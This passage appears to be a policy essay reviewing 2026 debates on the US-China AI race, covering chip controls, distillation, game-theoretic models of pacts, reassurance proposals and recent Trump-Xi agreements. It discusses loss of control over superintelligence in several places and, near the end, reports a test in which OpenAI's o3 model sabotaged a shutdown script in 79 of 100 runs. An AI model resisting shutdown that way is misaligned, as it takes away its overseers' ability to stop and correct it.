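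Arbel and Tokson think a leader often speeds up its competitors. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement will compound for long, because each further gain in performance has required a much larger increase in computing power. They add that a follower whose own models started improving themselves would soon catch up. They acknowledge that leads have lasted decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are difficult to copy. This suggests, as Anthropic would agree, that the durable American advantage lies more in chips than in models.

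The racers' main reply is that Chinese labs have kept up by cheating, above all through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that these campaigns are serious but do not fully explain China's progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. Graylin adds that most labs distil from one another, and that Chinese labs cannot see who copies them because anyone can run their models privately.

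Chan's position seems the most plausible, but the case for racing can hold even if distillation doesn't explain everything. It depends on Washington being able to stop distillation, which will be hard while American companies make their money by selling access to their models.

### Chip controls and the Chinese response

The United States has a far larger lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

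Anthropic attributes the narrow gap between American and Chinese models to loopholes in export controls as well as distillation. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

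Washington has not been consistent about closing these gaps. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China case by case (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Then in November BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to what it now calls "super intelligence" chips (BIS, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to have changed the gap between American and Chinese models, but it should help test whether remote access has been keeping Chinese labs close. If it has, and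 officials enforce the rule, the labs' models should fall further behind during 2027.

China has responded to the controls with something like balancing. It has wanted its own chip industry for decades and in 2014 set a goal of leading the field by 2030. But Chan says American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips and chipmaking tools generally, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 domestic firms supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

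The market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban would have reduced Nvidia's sales even if Chinese firms had not improved. Anthropic points out that Beijing's largest chip programmes came before the controls and have still left its chipmakers far behind. Both accounts can be right, since the controls probably made China try harder, but its efforts have not yet produced enough chips. Beijing itself also limits purchases from Nvidia. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy, and Graylin, writing in the spring of 2026, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that no purchases had gone through.

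Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term but speed up its chipmaking later. Whether that is a good trade depends on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens within two or three years, the delay is very valuable. If it takes fifteen years or never happens, Washington will have helped create a competitor that no longer needs American technology and is harder to influence.

### Turning AI into power

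A country with a large lead in AI models would still have to turn that lead into power over other states. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what it would do for its owner. He concludes that dominance would not follow automatically. AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not give its owner more power. Stokes considers effects on economic growth, control of information, military capability and domestic politics, as well as a possible loss of control over the AI itself, which could weaken the leader.

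In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre put more weight on institutions. They judge that the United States narrowly leads in inventing AI but is in a more precarious position in getting it adopted by the armed forces, the economy and the poorer countries that want cheap systems. The Pentagon buys slowly and lacks early access to the newest models. According to Graylin, a model can take more than 12 months to gain approval for secret military work, and American planners reportedly prepared recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. With delays this long, a three-month lead in developing AI is of little military use.

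Anthropic thinks a government could field a new AI capability within weeks, which is believable for hacking. But much of Aschenbrenner's list consists of physical things, such as drones, sensors and interceptors, which have to be manufactured in huge numbers. Even if a superintelligence designed the interceptors in a week, the country with more factories could still build them first. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, by Graylin's figures, and added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China might outbuild the United States.

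The Gulf War is also weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner suggests, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's deterrent, since many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks. Better sensors might still find missile launchers that are offline, so this objection answers only part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. But Posen's warning about surviving weapons would apply unless the sensors found nearly all of them.

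### Is China in the same race?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and Chinese labs concentrate on cheap models that can run on fewer chips. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the government's AI+ plan, and only a cautious promise in the five-year plan of March 2026 to "explore development paths" towards it. Spending also supports Chan's claim. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

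Stokes is less sure. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, although it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". The heads of several Chinese labs say they want to build it. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection in 2024. He expected the Communist Party to mobilise once AI's importance became obvious, and thought it reckless to plan on anything else. Arbel and Tokson reply that American racing may itself cause that mobilisation, as in any security dilemma.

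They also object that AI has no finish line, so neither country can win the race. Anthropic accepts this and describes an open-ended contest, but still wants a large lead. Aschenbrenner's version doesn't need a finish line either, only a period when one side is strong enough to dictate terms. China's intentions matter more for the pace of the race. If Beijing is not making an all-out attempt at AGI, American labs could take more time over safety with less risk of losing their lead, though not unlimited time, because Chinese labs have stayed within months of them without such an attempt.

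## The case for restraint, and the first US-China agreements

Opponents of the race often call for restraint, but they mean different policies by it. For Posen, restraint means fewer alliances and bases. Mutual AI restraint means that the United States and China both accept limits on building or using advanced AI. A government could adopt either policy without the other.

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply Posen's ideas to AI. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence still protects the United States and a gap in AI matters only if it endangers the homeland. Washington could therefore cut its commitments abroad and invest in data centres, energy and supply chains at home. It would also replace some soldiers with drones and loosen regulation so that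 AI firms can grow. Lonergan and Jensen would rely less on trade restrictions against China, which processes 90% of the world's rare earths and can retaliate.

This strategy would not slow AI down, since lighter regulation would probably speed up American labs, and Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to strive for the lead. The strategy is weakest on Taiwan. Lonergan and Jensen accept that the United States cannot easily replace the chip factories there and would secure supplies through economic partnerships. But a partnership would not stop a Chinese blockade, so a country that depends on Taiwanese chips has a reason to keep the kind of commitment that restraint would cut.

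Mutual AI restraint resembles the arms control in a cooperative security strategy, and it has the same problems that Posen and Ross saw there with detecting and punishing violations.

### Why winning could be dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief behind the race is also the best reason to avoid it. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then examine what a race would be like under these premises.

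A US bid for primacy through superintelligence would probably cause a war. Superintelligence can be decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, so a rival that sees it coming expects to lose the protection its survival depends on. That rival has a reason to attack while its deterrent still works. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

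The United States has no easy way to avoid this danger. Rivals that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, and power use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal a secret project. China might hold off if it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the American lead was too small to leave time for safety work. Better security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the models and erasing the lead, but it would also give Beijing more reason to use force.

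A country that got through all this could still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that it is both more likely and more harmful if the racers' premises are true. A system that can overpower the Chinese military could also overpower the American one. It would also have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, giving its developers little time to find new ways of controlling it. Competition would also draw money and people away from safety research.

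Even a controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. The advantage that would let the United States dictate to China would also let a few Americans dictate to everyone else, and make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would give voters almost no influence over it, although those who favor racing say they want to protect democracy.

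The argument is strong because anyone who dismisses most of these dangers on the grounds that AI will change the military balance only gradually also has much less reason to race for superintelligence.

It is much less clear how likely China is to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give two reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing. But Rendall et al. also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to start a war over it, but they are also less likely to fear losing control of AI, and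 a pact depends on that fear.

Rendall and colleagues add less dramatic ways a race could lead to war. It could encourage governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they could win. The United States might also lose the race. Like Arbel and Tokson, they fear that Washington could provoke China into a race it may not yet have joined.

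### When would a pact hold?

The race might still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, however dangerous the race is for both. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other keeps to it, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between the two. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 60 to a country, winning alone is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If racing alone ends in catastrophe with probability q and in victory otherwise, its expected value is 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. A country therefore gains by cheating on a pact only if q is below 20%. At a 10% risk, cheating is worth 80, which gives each country a reason to break the pact. At 30%, cheating is worth 40, so neither country wants to cheat if the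 other keeps its word.

When q is above 20%, a country is no longer tempted to cheat on a pact, but it may still need a lot of trust in its rival to keep one. Suppose q is still 30%, and a country gets −80 if it keeps the pact while its rival cheats and −40 if both race. It should then keep the pact only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep it too. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that require less trust. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a one-in-nine chance that the rival will cooperate is enough. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect, but this depends on how much worse it is to be cheated than for both to race, which nobody can measure.

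Beliefs about q matter as much as q itself, because a pact needs both governments to think the risk is above 20%. Better safety research would make a catastrophe less likely but would also make cheating on the pact more tempting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller model around the same idea. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but if it wins that way, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. Pausing slows it down but removes the risk from its own project. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to that.

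For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest where small advantages matter a lot, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values the states are in a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 both race. Restraint gets easier if losing is less painful or if it is less certain who would win. For example, if the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 times the value of a win instead of nothing, the threshold for a stable mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

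A lead makes a pact harder to keep. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader won't cheat on a pact if the harm from a catastrophe is above about 0.4, but the follower, who has more to gain by cheating, will be tempted until the harm reaches about 2.8. So in this model, negotiating from strength, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the United States to do, makes the weaker side a less reliable partner. The model leaves out threats, which a stronger country could use. It does support Aschenbrenner's idea of sharing the benefits, since giving the loser 0.3 would lower the follower's threshold from 2.8 to about 1.7.

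The model makes pausing look better by assuming that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe, which nobody knows how to do, and that one state still wins afterwards. It also treats the race as a single choice by two players. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and summit declarations from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

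### Reassurance and resilience

Some proposals aim to prevent war without requiring either country to stop building AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince China that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten China's survival. They call this restraint, but reassurance is a clearer name, because the United States could still develop the most powerful AI in the world.

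Promises alone would not be enough, since a dominant country could safely break them and its leaders or their aims may change. Spending money to show good faith would not help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly pay. It gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds.

Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to penalize aggression or make it impossible. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Congress could take more control over first strikes. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and engineers might one day build weapons that fire only in response to an attack.

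These measures are hard to verify. China would have to be confident that the AI systems it knew about would refuse to help with an attack, and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could fully reassure a rival that was certain Washington would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure, since even modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

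In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued in 2025 that states could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr objects that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to strike, so each would watch the other with growing paranoia.

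He combines the promise with better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences and prepare society to keep functioning during disruptions, so that an attacker could not expect to disable the country before it retaliated.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, also puts resilience first. It proposes protecting the American AI industry and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without aiming to win the race or slow it.

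Resilience needs no treaty and would be useful even if China cheated on one. But dispersed data centres would be a weak defence if superintelligence arrived suddenly. Mazarr expects it to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country pulls away. Protecting data centres also does not stop their owners from losing control of the AI inside them.

### The case against AI arms control

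Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any AI treaty. They think Beijing likes the idea of arms control because China is behind in AI. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese labs ignored it. They point to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the poor Soviet record on arms control.

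They also think that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section making this argument. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these will last five to ten years.

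Katzke and Futerman had already answered part of this. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. Treaties work best when inspectors can distinguish the banned activity from civilian work and check it without learning other military secrets. A project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep them separate from the computers that run their military AI.

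This answer works only while training needs so much hardware. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken it. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty that relies on counting data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail.

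Denying China chips has a similar weakness. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how diverted servers and cloud access already weaken export controls. If American officials cannot find these chips, the United States will struggle to enforce both its own controls and a treaty, although a treaty could at least give inspectors the right to look for them.

The history of Versailles is more worrying for supporters of a pact. The other powers knew that Germany was cheating and did nothing, so better verification would not have helped. Katzke and Futerman reply that a pact on superintelligence would need little enforcement, because neither country would want to build it if it trusted the other not to. But that holds only if both governments think the risk is high. In the invented example, a Chinese leadership that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would value cheating at 90 and restraint at 60,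 and Dodge and Hochberg would be right to expect it to cheat.

Their historical cases also differ from AI in an important way. A country that secretly builds superintelligence endangers itself because it might lose control of the system, a risk Germany did not face with its weapons when it rearmed. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, without instructions to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They don't consider whether results like this would make Beijing less eager to cheat.

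Rendall and colleagues suggest a less ambitious kind of cooperation that could continue even if a treaty failed. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Shared safety methods would help even a country that kept racing, although they might also make racing look safer.

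### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By November 2026, some people close to power in both countries were openly worried about the pace of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed American legislation that would let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but even this wait could use up most of a three-month lead over China. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it suggests that American researchers are no longer alone in fearing a loss of control.

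The governments have moved more cautiously. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

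The talks did not cover the harder questions. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that negotiators had kept chip controls out of the talks before the summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

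Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) recounts. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls with the rule on remote access. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the rule, arguing that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

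As officials have described them, none of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may train, how much computing power it may use, or how much of the work of building new AI systems it may hand over to AI. Officials have announced no inspections. The military understanding is also vague. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time only of "major" actions. A person who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day would arguably still count as involved.

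The incident channel could still be valuable because it might stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is closer to the reassurance Mazarr describes than to arms control, and both countries remain free to race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
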